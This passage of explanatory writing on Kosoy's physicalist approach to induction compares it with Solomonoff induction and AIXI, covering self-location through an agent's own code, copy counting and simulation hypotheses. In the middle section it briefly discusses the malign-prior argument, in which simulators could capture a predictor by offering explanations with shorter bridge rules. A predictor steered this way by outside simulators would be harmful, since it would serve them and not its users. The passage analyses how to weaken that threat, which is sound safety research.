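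In the physicalist version, a hypothesis describes the physical world and the outputs of programs together. The agent's source code is a program that takes a record as input and outputs an action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares two cases, one in which the program's output for a red room is "raise the left hand" and one in which it is "raise the right hand". If the physical world would differ between the two, that world is running the program on that input, and the agent exists there and sees a red room.

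The agent's own code takes the place of a locator. The number of copies doesn't matter, since a world either runs the program on a given input or doesn't. Kosoy thinks counting copies makes no sense. Two servers in different rooms might seem to be two copies of an AI, but it is less clear how many copies there are when one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or has thicker wires.

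Worlds A and B both run a program with the record 0110 as its input, so this theory neither favors B for having three matching places nor divides B's probability among them. In B, the program next runs on a record that ends in 0 and also on one that ends in 1, and the hypothesis includes both runs.

Kosoy believes that this would weaken the malign-prior argument. An ordinary predictor needs *bridge rules*, which translate a physical description of the world into what its camera shows and can be very long. If simulators offer it an explanation whose bridge rules are 100 bits shorter, it will favour that explanation by 2^100 to 1. A physicalist agent doesn't use bridge rules, so simulators have none to shorten. It would also give a trillion simulations no more weight than one, which should make Taylor's copies less effective, although a simple world containing even one simulation might still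 compete with the real one.

Kosoy also notes that an AI and its designers can have the same evidence and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation, because each starts from its own point of view. Robert Aumann proved that people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree in this way. Kosoy conjectures that a similar theorem holds for physicalist agents in the same universe.

AIXI couldn't discover this theory by treating it as another hypothesis. The hypothesis would have to contain AIXI's source code, which is infinitely long because AIXI is uncomputable. Kosoy thinks an agent with access to a suitable computer might discover the theory, if the computer could run a short version of the agent.

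Looking for one's own code also requires a definition of what it means for a physical object to run a program. *Does SI disfavor computationalism* (2025) discusses this while considering an argument that Solomonoff induction should favour theories of consciousness that identify experience with something physical, such as a pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field, over theories that identify it with a computation. To find a computation in a mass of particles, a program has to recognise electrical components, then logic gates, then machine code and perhaps several programming languages, and each layer adds bits to the program's length.

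The essay argues against the conclusion, on the suspicion that one simple definition of running a program covers all the layers. But it describes the problem as unsolved and adds that the right definition might be uncomputable, which would make it infinitely complex by Solomonoff's standard. Kosoy's test with the two hands is one candidate definition. A predictor using Solomonoff induction would need extra bits to specify the definition, whereas Kosoy and Appel build it into the agent's reasoning before its first observation.
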